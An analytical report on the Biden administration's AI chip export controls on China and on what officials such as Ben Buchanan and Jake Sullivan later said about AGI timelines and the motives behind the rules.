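# What Biden Officials Later Said About AGI and the Chip Export Controls

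## The officials, the chip controls and the meaning of AGI

On 7 October 2022, President Joe Biden's administration restricted the export to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the equipment for making them. It revised and widened the rules several times before it left office in January 2025. Since late 2024, several of the officials responsible have described what they expected AI to become in speeches and interviews, and some have spoken of artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving within years. AGI here means an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. The controls were an early government response to AGI if the officials imposed them because they thought such a system was close, but they belong to a much older kind of policy if the reason was that faster computers help armies.

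### Why chips, and what the rules restricted

Companies train a large AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations on thousands of chips at once, and they run the finished model on similar hardware. People in the field call this computing power *compute*. Governments struggle to stop algorithms and datasets from crossing borders because both are easy to copy. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and few companies can design or make the best ones. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington soon after the rules came out, cites an estimate that the American chip designer Nvidia accounted for 95 percent of AI chip sales in China.

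A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips might design its own, but it would then need design software, which American firms dominate, and a factory, which depends on American machines. If China tried to build the machines itself, it would need American components. CSIS identifies the chips, software, machines and components as four chokepoints. It argues that the administration had to close all four together, because a ban on chip sales alone would have given Chinese chip designers the customers they had never been able to win.

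The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rules. BIS announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that exporters now needed a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, or anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to supply Chinese factories making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, or memory chips past comparable thresholds. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial", while BIS would judge those for foreign-owned factories in China case by case. Americans needed a licence even to help an advanced Chinese factory with its work. BIS also claimed authority over certain chips made abroad under the foreign direct product rule, which extends American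 export law to foreign goods made with American technology.

According to CSIS, a chip had to perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more to be banned under the rule. The speed of the links between chips matters little for a games console but a great deal for a data centre, so the drafters plainly had large AI models and supercomputers in mind. The test doesn't show what they thought those models would become.

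The other is the ban's breadth, which could suggest a fear of Chinese AI as such because the ban covered every customer in China, including civilian companies. CSIS offers another explanation. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. An official who had no views on AGI and only wanted to keep chips from the Chinese military could have concluded from this that only a blanket ban would work.

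### Chronology

- **2021.** A small group of technology specialists joins the White House. The Wire China, a magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025, reports that the incoming administration had set them to work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the transition. They extended the plan to AI chips themselves.
- **Early 2022.** Biden approves the controls, by the magazine's account.
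- **August 2022.** Officials privately tell Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell its two leading AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China.
- **7 October 2022.** BIS publishes the rules.
- **November 2022.** The AI company OpenAI releases ChatGPT, the chatbot that made recent progress in AI visible to the general public.
- **17 October 2023.** BIS drops the test of link speed, adds a limit on performance relative to chip size, and covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) sets out.
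- **2 December 2024.** BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory (which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy) and 24 more types of equipment, and adds 140 entities to its trade blacklist, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).
- **13 January 2025.** BIS announces the AI diffusion rule, which extends chip licensing to a broad set of other countries, with national allocations and exceptions for allies; the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) also describes controls on the most advanced closed AI models.
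- **January 2025.** The administration ends.
- **December 2024 onwards.** The retrospective accounts appear, a few in the administration's last weeks and the rest after it.

The 2023 update responded to a workaround by Nvidia. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the company had slowed the links on its A100 and H100 chips to 400 and 300 gigabytes a second, respectively, and sold the altered chips in China as the A800 and H800. Companies never had to comply with the diffusion rule, because two days before the compliance date the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

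The date of Biden's approval is the least certain in the list, since The Wire China names no source for it. Two other recollections are consistent with it. Two people told the magazine that at a Christmas party in 2021, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, asked why the United States should not do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China. Ben Buchanan, who worked on the controls at the White House, said in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, that the decision to go ahead was made in 2022, but he did not name a month.

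Even if the approval came some months later than reported, the rule was still published before ChatGPT's release. Any beliefs these officials held about AI when they acted were therefore based on earlier and thinner evidence, such as GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. BIS wrote the later rules after ChatGPT, when talk of AGI had become much more common, so a belief that played no part in the October 2022 rule could still have shaped those of 2024 or 2025.

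### The officials

Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser throughout the administration. His staff worked at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy across departments. Tarun Chhabra coordinated the NSC's technology work from 2021 to 2025, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Several former officials described him to The Wire China as a key architect of the controls. He now heads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic. Chris McGuire held posts at the State Department and the White House science office before serving as the NSC's deputy senior director for technology and national security from 2022 to 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire*.

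Buchanan served in the White House for all four years, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025) reports that he became special adviser for AI, his best-known title, only in June 2023. Before that he held a more junior post, as a director for technology and national security at the NSC. He gave one of his accounts while still in government, at a think-tank event on 9 December 2024 transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

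Saif Khan held the same NSC directorship and later advised the Secretary of Commerce on AI. IFP's *Saif Khan* gives his Commerce title as Counselor, while the Department of Commerce's *Saif Khan* gives it as Senior Advisor. Khan was in the administration by 2021, according to The Wire China. Jason Matheny held several senior White House roles between March 2021 and June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), so he had left before the rules came out. He now runs the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

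Gina Raimondo was Biden's Secretary of Commerce, and Alan Estevez, her Under Secretary for Industry and Security, ran BIS. Estevez was in the post by July 2022, when he told Congress he was reviewing export controls on China, and both were still in office in January 2025. They were responsible for the text of the rules, but the idea for them came largely from the NSC staff.

Matheny had led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank where Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan had also worked. McGuire had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up. CSET's scholars and the commission had called for tighter controls on chip technology before the five joined the administration. Because of this shared background, any agreement among them about what they were thinking in 2021 is weaker evidence than agreement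 among five independent witnesses.

### Four beliefs about AI

People use "AGI" to mean different things. One speaker may mean a system as capable as a good office worker, another a system that outdoes the best scientists, and the two could arrive years apart. An *AI timeline* is a belief about when AI will reach a given level, so it is hard to interpret unless the speaker names the level. Below, a "short" timeline means one that puts AGI within about a decade.

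At least four separate beliefs can lie behind a remark such as "we saw where AI was going":

1. AI matters to national power.
2. More compute yields better AI.
3. AGI is possible.
4. AGI is near.

The belief about compute rests on *scaling laws*, measured patterns in how AI models improve predictably as compute, data and model size grow. Buchanan credits a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who later founded Anthropic, with putting mathematics behind an earlier intuition. The simplest form is a power law, $L \approx aC^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the model's error at predicting text, $C$ is the compute used to train it, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor, $10^{-\alpha}$.

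That formula doesn't specify how low the error must fall before a model can do almost any human cognitive task, or when that will happen. To get a date for AGI from a scaling law, a person has to guess both that error level and how fast companies will buy chips. Someone can therefore be entirely convinced by scaling laws and have no opinion on when AGI will come.

The beliefs about national power and compute are enough to justify chip controls. If AI helps an army, and chips make better AI, then denying a rival chips weakens its army, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI. The belief about compute is necessary, because an official who thought that talent or data decided the contest would have guarded those instead. Believing only that AGI is possible gives nobody a reason to hurry, since it might be a century away. Expecting AGI soon is a reason for chip controls only if one also thinks that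 AGI will take a great deal of compute.

A short timeline does change how an official weighs long-term harms. Critics in 2022 warned that the ban would strengthen China's chip industry in the long run. An official who expected AGI within ten years could accept that risk, because the damage would come after the years that mattered most. An official with no date in mind needed an answer to the critics, and the administration had one in the equipment controls, which hold back Chinese chip factories. The package makes sense with or without a short timeline, so its design cannot show whether officials had one in mind.

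### What it means for a belief to drive a policy

To say that short timelines "drove" the controls could be any of three claims, and they differ a good deal in strength.

- The belief was *necessary*: without it, the administration would not have imposed the controls.
- The belief *added weight*: the administration would have imposed some controls anyway, but later, or on fewer products, or with less willingness to hurt American companies and press allies.
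- The belief was *present but made no difference*: officials held it, perhaps sincerely and for years, and would have written the same rules without it.

Each claim is about what would have happened otherwise, which no document records directly. Each must also specify whose belief it concerns. A junior official might not have spent 2021 working on chips without a conviction about AGI, even if that conviction meant nothing to the president who approved the result. Biden could have given his reported instructions without having heard of AGI. Former officials told The Wire China that he urged his team to keep the controls narrow and to "use a scalpel", but told them to "go for the jugular" on technological competition with China more broadly.

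When officials explain their reasons, it is also easy to confuse a motive, which is what moved someone to act, with a justification, which is a reason that would make the act right whether or not it moved anyone. An official who says that the controls were right even if AGI never arrives has offered a justification. It may be a good one, but it is compatible with all three claims about what drove the policy.

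## Ben Buchanan: AGI within a presidential term, and controls that did not need it

Ben Buchanan gave two long interviews in the year after he left the White House. In March 2025 he forecast that something close to AGI would probably arrive before President Donald Trump's term ended. Late that year he argued that the chip controls were sound policy whether or not anyone believed in AGI. These views are compatible, and what he said doesn't show that he wanted to restrict China's chips because he saw AGI coming, or that AGI had nothing to do with it.

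### The forecast of March 2025

Buchanan called the journalist Ezra Klein after the administration ended, and Klein had the impression that Buchanan wanted to warn people. Klein (2025) began *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an episode of his New York Times podcast, by asking Buchanan what was coming. Buchanan replied that he expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems". He said he didn't love the term artificial general intelligence, but thought it would fit "in the next couple of years", and "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency".

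He then gave what he called a canonical definition of AGI, "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do", but said of the next four years or so, "I don't know that we'll quite see that". He expected "something like that", a system of remarkable breadth that would also, in some cases, exceed human abilities whatever the discipline. When Klein suggested systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, Buchanan agreed but added "or key parts of" such jobs.

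So he was fairly confident that within a few years people would reasonably apply the label AGI to the best systems, but unsure that those systems would do almost everything a human mind can do. He gave no probability for either. His timeline was still short, since it would be odd to expect systems to come close to that stricter standard by 2029 and then take much longer to meet it.

Quotations from the episode can easily lose these qualifications, because Klein and his producers made bolder claims around them.

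| Source of the claim | What arrives | When | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the episode | AI that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task | "just a couple of years" | Reported as what insiders tell Klein |
| Klein, in his introduction | AI that can do basically anything a person does at a computer, better than most people | Two to three years | "I think they're right" |
| Buchanan | Systems that the term AGI will fit | A couple of years, within Trump's presidency | "Quite likely" |
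| Buchanan | AI that can do almost any cognitive task a human can | Four years or so | Unsure |

The title goes further than any of them. Buchanan had been out of government for six weeks and was giving his own opinion. He never said that the government had concluded anything about AGI, let alone that it knew AGI was coming. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that the episode treated AGI as imminent "with too much certainty", but his complaint was about Klein. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* says Buchanan thinks transformative AI will probably arrive before the end of the decade, which is closer to what he said.

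Buchanan based his forecast on "trend lines that looked very clear", which he said he had seen in the White House, where he had no corporate interest in hype. He said AI companies rarely lobbied for particular policies, apart from help with their need for electricity. Mostly they kept telling him that powerful AI was "coming much sooner than you think" and that the government should get ready. His view was therefore less independent of the companies than his job title suggests, although he could also check the trend himself using their published results.

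Klein later pressed Buchanan on why the White House had left no plans ready if it had believed that AI was about to upend the labour market. Buchanan said that he and his colleagues had talked to economists in 2023 and 2024, but that any serious response needed Congress, and that Congress was never going to act in time. He said they had been "building a foundation" for something "not going to arrive during our time in office".

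That remark shows only that Buchanan did not expect AGI, or the disruption he associated with it, before January 2025. An official who expected AGI in 2027 or in 2050 could have said the same. Buchanan was also talking about jobs and the readiness of government, not explaining the chip controls. He added that the trend was "even clearer now than it was then", meaning than in 2023 and 2024. By his own account, he was more confident in March 2025 than he had been in office, so we can't assume he was as confident in October 2022.

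### China and the purpose of a lead

Klein told Buchanan that nearly everyone in Washington agreed on one goal, reaching AGI before China, and asked why it mattered. Buchanan said that "AGI or transformative AI" would bring profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities. He quoted President John F. Kennedy's 1962 speech on going to the moon, in which Kennedy argued that the United States needed "a position of preeminence" in space to help decide whether it would be peaceful.

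When asked to describe a world in which China reached AGI first, Buchanan chose what he called a narrow case. A country with better AI could find more flaws in an adversary's software, break into more networks, and then use AI to sort through everything it had stolen. He also gave the example of satellite photographs, which the United States collects in far greater numbers than its analysts can examine. None of these uses requires AGI, and the advantage in each grows gradually as AI improves. He made a similar argument to Legal Tech News in June 2025, when he spoke of national security applications "that I want the United States to have before China does, full stop".

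Buchanan gave a different reason when Klein worried that two rival powers were racing to build something neither understood. He said he shared much of that discomfort, and that it was part of the appeal of export controls. He said chips were a choke point that could "differentially slow the Chinese down" and give the United States a lead. Ideally, in his view, the United States would use that lead to work on safety and coordination, possibly including coordination with China.

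The reasoning is that if two countries are nearly even in AI, neither dares to hold back a new system for another six months of testing, because the other may use the time to pull ahead. A country with a two-year lead has time for those six months of testing. It could try to gain that lead by developing AI faster, but that would mean taking the risks the lead was meant to avoid. Chip controls widen the gap by slowing the other country instead.

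This argument differs from the idea that faster computers help armies, because it works only if AI itself may become dangerous enough to be worth slowing down for. Of everything Buchanan said to Klein, it is the closest to an AGI rationale for the controls. But he called it "part of" their appeal, presented using the lead for safety as his own preference, and spoke in the present tense, in 2025. He didn't say that anyone had made the argument in the meetings of 2021 and 2022.

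Klein objected that cutting off China's chips might create the race that Buchanan wanted to avoid. Before entering government, Buchanan had studied this problem, known as the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself look like threats to another. He replied that refusing to sell a country the most advanced technology was not a declaration of war, and added that he had flown to Geneva to talk to Chinese officials about AI safety. Klein thought the Chinese government had understood perfectly well what Washington was doing. Buchanan conceded the point "to some degree" but said he didn't regret the controls "for a second".

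He was equally firm about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply trained models had caused American technology shares to fall in January 2025. Many people took its success as proof that chips mattered less than Washington had assumed. Buchanan answered that DeepSeek's chief executive had named advanced chips, rather than money or talent, as the company's main obstacle. He added that American companies were finding similar efficiencies and could apply them to far more hardware. He wanted to "tighten the screws". His argument depended on the importance of compute and didn't require a forecast of AGI. If algorithms alone could close the gap, the case for the controls would fail however near AGI was.

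Towards the end of the interview, he argued that it was consistent to expect a transformative technology soon and yet have no detailed plan for 2027 or 2028, since a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He made an exception for chip controls, which he called "a robustly good thing that we could do early" to buy space. "Robustly good" means good across many futures, including those where the forecast is wrong.

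### The account he gave ChinaTalk

About nine months later, Buchanan told Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, how he had come to care about chips. He had become curious about AI around 2014 and 2015 but admitted he had not known then where it was heading. The turning point came between 2018 and 2020, as the scaling laws became clear. He had the paper by Amodei and colleagues, and GPT-3, released in May 2020, was a working example of a company spending much more on computing and getting a much more capable model. That summer he argued in print that American policy should focus less on data and more on computing power.

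He said this evidence gave him and others who were about to join the administration "conviction about the importance of computing power". Looking back from late 2025, he could easily have said conviction about AGI instead. He described what they brought to the White House in 2021 as hypotheses that he believed "but couldn't prove to anyone". The hypotheses were that AI would matter to national security, affect cyber operations and the competition with China, and keep improving as companies used more compute. These correspond to two of the four beliefs set out earlier, those about national power and compute. The nearest he came to a timeline was saying that, once he had looked closely, it was possible to "project forward to see where it was headed". He did not specify a year or a level of ability.

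Buchanan named the small group that pressed for controls from 2021: Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan, Teddy Collins and himself. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Jake Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" at a time when most of the government was thinking about COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. They still had to get the plan past other departments, and he remembered someone telling him in a meeting that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but the rest of them were dealing with practice. He thought some resistance was fair, since the plan would cut off the world's most populous country from an important technology and hurt a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

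Earlier in the interview Schneider had asked whether the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States, had been an AGI policy from the start. Buchanan said that it was "not an AGI-focused policy at all". It was a supply-chain policy, and a person could support it without believing in AGI "or even really powerful AI systems". He treated the export controls separately:

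> "those policies don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies"

Buchanan said that officials had justified the controls by talking about nuclear weapons, cryptologic modelling and the other things China could do with the chips "before even considering really powerful AI systems". Weapons designers simulate warheads on supercomputers, and code-breaking also takes a lot of computing. He said that everything in that justification was "completely true" and that the controls were long overdue regardless of AGI. He again called them "robustly good", as he had with Klein.

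Buchanan flatly denied that the CHIPS Act was about AGI, but said only that the export controls didn't *need* to be. One phrase from a live conversation is weak evidence. Still, if AGI had played no part in the group's thinking about chips, he could have said so as directly as he had just done for the CHIPS Act.

Elsewhere in the interview, when asked what he would have done differently, Buchanan listed several technical changes and then said that the "core intuition and motivation for the policy" had held up well. He didn't say what that motivation was, but he had opened the conversation by listing AI's importance to national security and its dependence on compute as ideas that had held up since 2021. He probably meant these. Someone who holds them has to believe that AI will become powerful, but doesn't need a particular view of how powerful or how soon.

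Buchanan's ranking of the policy fits this reading better than it fits the nuclear rationale. He recalled that Jason Matheny had asked whether the government could find ten more opportunities like this one. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he knew of no other on that scale, and that chips, chipmaking equipment and AI together offered "by far the highest leverage". Someone convinced by the scaling laws in 2021 could easily have thought that slowing China's AI was the biggest move available to the United States. It is hard to see why anyone would have thought the same about slowing its warhead simulations, since China has had nuclear weapons since 1964.

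### Whether the accounts conflict

Buchanan's forecast of AGI between 2025 and 2029 doesn't contradict his remark that the export controls were justified without assuming AGI. Neither statement shows what he was thinking about when the administration drew up the controls.

There is little sign that Buchanan changed his story between the interviews. He had already told Klein that the controls were good in many futures. He told Schneider on ChinaTalk that their best defence was that "it buys us time", and that a country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. His emphasis did shift, because he wanted to use the time for safety and coordination when he spoke to Klein, but focused on getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies when he spoke to Schneider. He compared AI to the tank, which the British and French invented during the First World War and the Germans used to better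 effect in the Second. But Klein had asked him about a dangerous race to AGI and Schneider about how the government should use AI, which explains much of the difference.

The tank comparison fits poorly with one version of the AGI story, in which the first country to build AGI wins everything. Someone who believed that would have little reason to worry about how quickly generals learn to use the technology. Buchanan worried about it a great deal. He said he would never advise a nation to "bank its entire future on superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, though he would not advise one to give up preeminence in AI either.

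It is harder to establish what he believed in October 2022, because he did not say in either interview when he formed his AGI forecast. In the conversation with Klein, almost everything he dated about the White House's growing concern comes from 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release. He and his colleagues began watching DeepSeek around November 2023, started to worry about electricity for data centres late that year, and talked to economists about jobs in 2023 and 2024. The National Security Memorandum on AI that he cited came in October 2024. The interviews are consistent with Buchanan having privately expected AGI by the end of the 2020s ever since he read the scaling-laws paper. They are also consistent with him entering government convinced that compute mattered, with no particular date in mind, and settling on one as the models improved.

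Buchanan's remarks about justification give reasons for the controls that would have been enough without AGI. There are two problems with treating those remarks as evidence that AGI was not a motive.

Buchanan had to persuade people who didn't share his convictions. He says that in 2021 he couldn't even prove that AI would keep improving with more compute. It would have been harder still to convince sceptical departments that AGI was a few years off, so a sensible official would have led with nuclear weapons and code-breaking whatever else he believed. The same was true in late 2025, when the controls still needed support from people who thought talk of AGI was hype. Buchanan doesn't say that he held anything back, and he may have found the military reasons sufficient. But we would expect him to give the same justification in either case, so we can't use it to tell which is right.

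The other problem is Buchanan's own word "overdue". If concerns about nuclear weapons and code-breaking had been enough to bring about the controls, the government should have acted earlier, because both concerns were decades old. The Obama administration had acted on such concerns with its 2015 ban on Intel's sales, but it stopped well short of restricting a whole class of chips for every customer in China. These concerns may have justified the broader policy, but they evidently weren't enough to get it adopted. Part of what had changed by 2022 was surely the harder American attitude to China in general. By Buchanan's account, another part was the arrival of a handful of people who were convinced about AI and compute and were willing to spend two years pushing for the controls.

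This suggests that a belief about AI was a cause of the controls, but it doesn't show that a short AGI timeline was necessary. Buchanan credits scaling laws for the new conviction, and those alone could have produced it. He gives no reason to think that he and his colleagues would have forgone the controls if they hadn't expected AGI soon.

A short timeline might still have made him want stricter controls. "My view was always maximalist", he told ChinaTalk, adding that he would have liked to do "even more, even faster". He would have restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier and introduced the limit on performance relative to chip size in 2022, instead of 2023, when BIS adopted it. He also mentioned a more aggressive option, a blanket ban on chipmaking equipment under the foreign direct product rule in place of negotiations with the Dutch and Japanese governments. He attributed all this to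 his disposition and didn't mention AGI. If a short timeline did contribute to his preference for stricter controls, its clearest effects would be in measures that the administration left out in October 2022 because Sullivan and others had to weigh concerns that Buchanan, in his words "a dork like me", did not.

### His work for AI companies

Klein recommended Buchanan to listeners partly because he was "not a guy working for an AI lab". That had at least partly changed by the late-2025 interview, in which Buchanan said, "I do some advising for Anthropic and other cyber and AI companies". He disclosed this while discussing an Anthropic report on hackers whom the company linked to China, and said he had nothing to do with the report. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* also lists him as an adviser to Anthropic.

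The tie bears on his testimony because, as Klein put it to him, AI companies want the controls and semiconductor companies don't. An adviser to Anthropic who defends the controls is therefore defending a policy his client favours. An AI company may also benefit when people believe its products will soon be enormously powerful.

None of this is much reason to doubt his account of 2020. He published his argument for computing power that summer, before Anthropic existed, and he defended the controls to Klein before he made the disclosure. He also mentions that the scaling-laws paper that convinced him was written by people who went on to found Anthropic, which he now advises. This doesn't make the paper wrong, but Buchanan and Anthropic drew their confidence from the same evidence, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

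### Where the forecast stands

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so as of October 2026 Buchanan's forecast has a little over two years to run. AI systems have improved a great deal since he made it. In a later interview with the CBS News contributor Chris Krebs, quoted by the left-leaning site AlterNet, he described the current models as "generally capable" and said they could do expert tasks in many areas. According to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, he has co-written a book called *The Bitter Struggle*, whose subtitle mentions superintelligence, and still argues that the United States should build a lead over China and use it to prioritise safety.

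Other people's forecasts still differ by decades. Some researchers and company leaders expect AI to take over much of their own research before the term ends, while many experts in formal surveys put AGI around the middle of the century. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what counts as AGI, since a system that does most office tasks well would meet one definition and fail another. Buchanan's wording is open to the same dispute. In 2029, his admirers could plausibly claim that "something like" AGI had arrived, and his critics could just as plausibly reply that no system could do almost every cognitive task a human can.

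Even if it becomes clear whether Buchanan's forecast was right, that would tell us little about what officials believed in 2022, because a mistaken belief can still drive a policy. The United States built the atomic bomb partly for fear that Germany would build one first, though the German programme turned out to be nowhere near success. Similarly, a long delay before AGI would not show that Buchanan had never expected it soon. If AGI does arrive by January 2029, that will vindicate a judgement he expressed in March 2025, after seeing more than two years of progress made since BIS wrote the first rules. It may also make later recollections of 2022 less reliable, because people tend to remember having expected what happened.

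## Jake Sullivan's farewell statements, December 2024 to January 2025

As national security adviser, Jake Sullivan could take a proposal from Buchanan and his colleagues to the president or drop it, so his expectations about AI mattered more to the fate of the controls than those of any one member of his staff. In his last five weeks in office, he gave interviews or spoke publicly at least six times. AI came up late in the first of these and was the whole subject of the last. He never used the term AGI in the published transcripts or quotations, and when he explained the older chip controls, he usually gave a military reason.

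### Chips and the Chinese military

On 17 December 2024, Sullivan spoke to the political scientist Ian Bremmer at 92Y, a cultural centre in New York (GZERO Media, *An Interview with outgoing US National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan*). According to the White House transcript (2024), most of the conversation was about wars and diplomacy. Sullivan himself brought up the chip controls, as an example of how his talks with China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, had changed.

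Sullivan said the administration had protected advanced American technology to keep the Chinese military from using it "to threaten us or our allies", and he named advanced semiconductors and the equipment for making them. The October 2022 rules restricted exactly those two things, so his statement counts as an explanation of the rules. A moment later he described the aim as stopping Western technology from "being used by the PRC" (People's Republic of China), without mentioning the military. The second version fits the rules better, because they also covered civilian customers, but he didn't seem to intend a distinction.

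Sullivan had diplomatic reasons to prefer the narrower version. He and Wang met every few months and talked for 12 to 15 hours over two days. The Chinese side had at first answered the controls with what Sullivan called "basically a screed". By 2024, he said, they were asking each other where economics ended and national security began. An American official in those talks, speaking at a publicly livestreamed event, would want China to hear that the controls had a limited, military purpose. The military reason may well have been sincere, but we would expect him to give it even if he had others.

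Bremmer later asked Sullivan what worried him most about American AI companies over the next couple of years. Sullivan called the companies' lead over foreign rivals "a national asset" and worried about whether start-ups could still compete. He also described a dilemma the administration was then trying to settle: how to keep the most advanced AI in the United States while still letting the rest of the world use American technology. The one thing that made him nervous was the supply of clean energy "to power the compute necessary" to stay at the cutting edge. He plainly believed that better AI needs more compute, but he didn't use the question to predict how good AI would get, or when.

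Sullivan's view of China was also hard to reconcile with a race to AGI that one side wins outright. He expected "a steady state of competition" between two powers that would have to live alongside each other, while some people in Washington, including the former congressman Mike Gallagher, wanted the United States to aim for the defeat of the Chinese Communist Party. But Sullivan was discussing regime change, not AI, so this is only slight evidence of what he thought about AGI.

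*Jake Sullivan on Biden's foreign policy legacy and Trump's unconventional tactics* (Schifrin, Sagalyn and Kopelev), the transcript of a PBS television interview of 10 January 2025, does not mention AI. Sullivan said that Biden's protection of American technology was among the steps that would "play out over the course of a decade or more". He was explaining why voters had not rewarded Biden, and he listed technology protection alongside investment in manufacturing, which does take a decade to show results, so the remark is weak evidence that he thought the next few years would not be decisive. When the interviewer asked what he wished he had had more time to accomplish, he said the list was very long and talked about alliances and adversaries.

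### The day of the diffusion rule

Three days later, Sullivan called AI the most consequential thing happening in the world. The Commerce Department had issued the AI diffusion rule that morning (Axios, 2025), and he took questions from the White House press corps soon after noon.

In the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2025), Sullivan mentioned AI only once in his long opening statement, in a list with biotechnology and quantum technology. When a reporter asked how historians should sum up Biden's foreign policy in two or three sentences, he talked about stronger allies, weaker enemies, American strength and staying out of war.

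Another reporter asked why the administration was issuing new limits on AI chips in its final days. Sullivan answered that officials had been working on the rule "for going on a year now". He said they had struggled to keep the frontier of AI in the United States and among close allies while letting other countries buy the hardware they needed, and that the work had taken many meetings of senior officials and conversations with the president. He didn't say that a recent jump in AI had forced the administration to act, though that answer would have raised the question of why it hadn't acted sooner.

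Then someone asked for the greatest geopolitical threat facing the country. Sullivan said he could point to Chinese aggression or to Russia, but that the most consequential thing in the world was the "scale, pace, and breathtaking speed" with which AI was going to transform it. He argued that AI would work either for the United States or against it, so the country had to stay ahead and shape the rules. He said the stakes were "just profound" if China determined the future of AI.

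The headline of the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025) goes slightly beyond what Sullivan said. The reporter asked about a threat, but Sullivan used a different word, one that covers good outcomes as well as bad. The danger he described was that China might lead in AI. He said AI would change the world at "breathtaking speed", but he didn't give a date or specify a level of ability.

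Sullivan had a reason to stress AI's importance, because the rule allowed 120 days for comment and Donald Trump's administration would decide whether to keep it. He told the reporters that preserving America's lead should not be a partisan matter, and made the same case that day in an interview reported in Bloomberg News' *Biden Aide*. He said the rule was meant to maintain American leadership in frontier AI and to ensure that American rather than Chinese technology powered AI development around the world. He thought corporate leaders "by and large" accepted the need for trade restrictions, although Nvidia was lobbying hard against them. He said he would be "surprised" if the new administration studied the matter for 120 days and concluded that it didn't need the rule at all, but it withdrew the rule four months later.

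In the Bloomberg interview, Sullivan justified the new rule by the need to lead in AI, whereas a month earlier he had justified the older controls by the need to keep chips from the Chinese military. The new rule's wider scope is a simpler explanation for this difference than a change in what officials believed after ChatGPT. The diffusion rule covered most of the world, and officials could not defend limits on sales to friendly countries purely by pointing to the Chinese military. Some still used the military argument. Axios reported them as saying that the rule would keep AI from fuelling Beijing's military development by closing the route through third countries. Officials used both reasons in January 2025, and Sullivan chose between them depending on the question.

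### The nearest he came to a date

On 14 January Sullivan appeared with Mike Waltz, the congressman Trump had chosen to succeed him, at a ceremonial handover recorded in the United States Institute of Peace's *Passing the Baton* (2025). The moderator, former national security adviser Stephen Hadley, asked both men what the new administration would find most pressing. Sullivan began with urgent matters, such as the California wildfires and a ceasefire in Gaza, and then discussed the long competition with China. He next turned to the "epochal challenge" of AI, which he said would transform societies, economies and national security "just in the time that Mike will sit in this seat".

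If Waltz had served a full presidential term, that would have meant by January 2029. Buchanan would soon predict that something like AGI would arrive in the same period. But Buchanan described how capable the systems would be, while Sullivan described their effects. AI could transform an economy while still being far from able to do most human cognitive work, and a company could build AGI in 2028 without the economy changing much until years later. Sullivan may have had AGI in mind, but his prediction doesn't imply it.

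In the same answer, Sullivan also came closest to linking the controls to AI. He said the administration had taken "some steps" to preserve and extend its lead in AI over competitors. These presumably included the chip rules. But when Hadley turned to China a few minutes later, Sullivan repeated the familiar argument that the United States had to stop China from using advanced technologies with "national security applications" against it or its friends.

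### Sullivan's words and Axios's

Sullivan's most dramatic farewell statement is his interview with Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, published on 18 January, two days before he left office. The column opens with a warning, not in quotation marks, that the next few years will determine whether AI leads to catastrophe and whether China or America prevails. Much of the rest mixes Sullivan's words with the columnists' own, and the columnists wrote the parts that sound most like a short AGI timeline.

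| Subject | Words quoted from Sullivan | The column's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| When | None | "The next few years" |
| How capable | "the sheer capability in the hands of a private actor" | A technology "many believe will be smarter and more capable than humans" |
| Pace | "a new frontier" | Progress beats projections and comes "in months, not years" |
| Harm | "dramatic, and dramatically negative" | "potentially existential" |
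| Reason for chip controls | None | To keep China from "beating us to the AI punch" |

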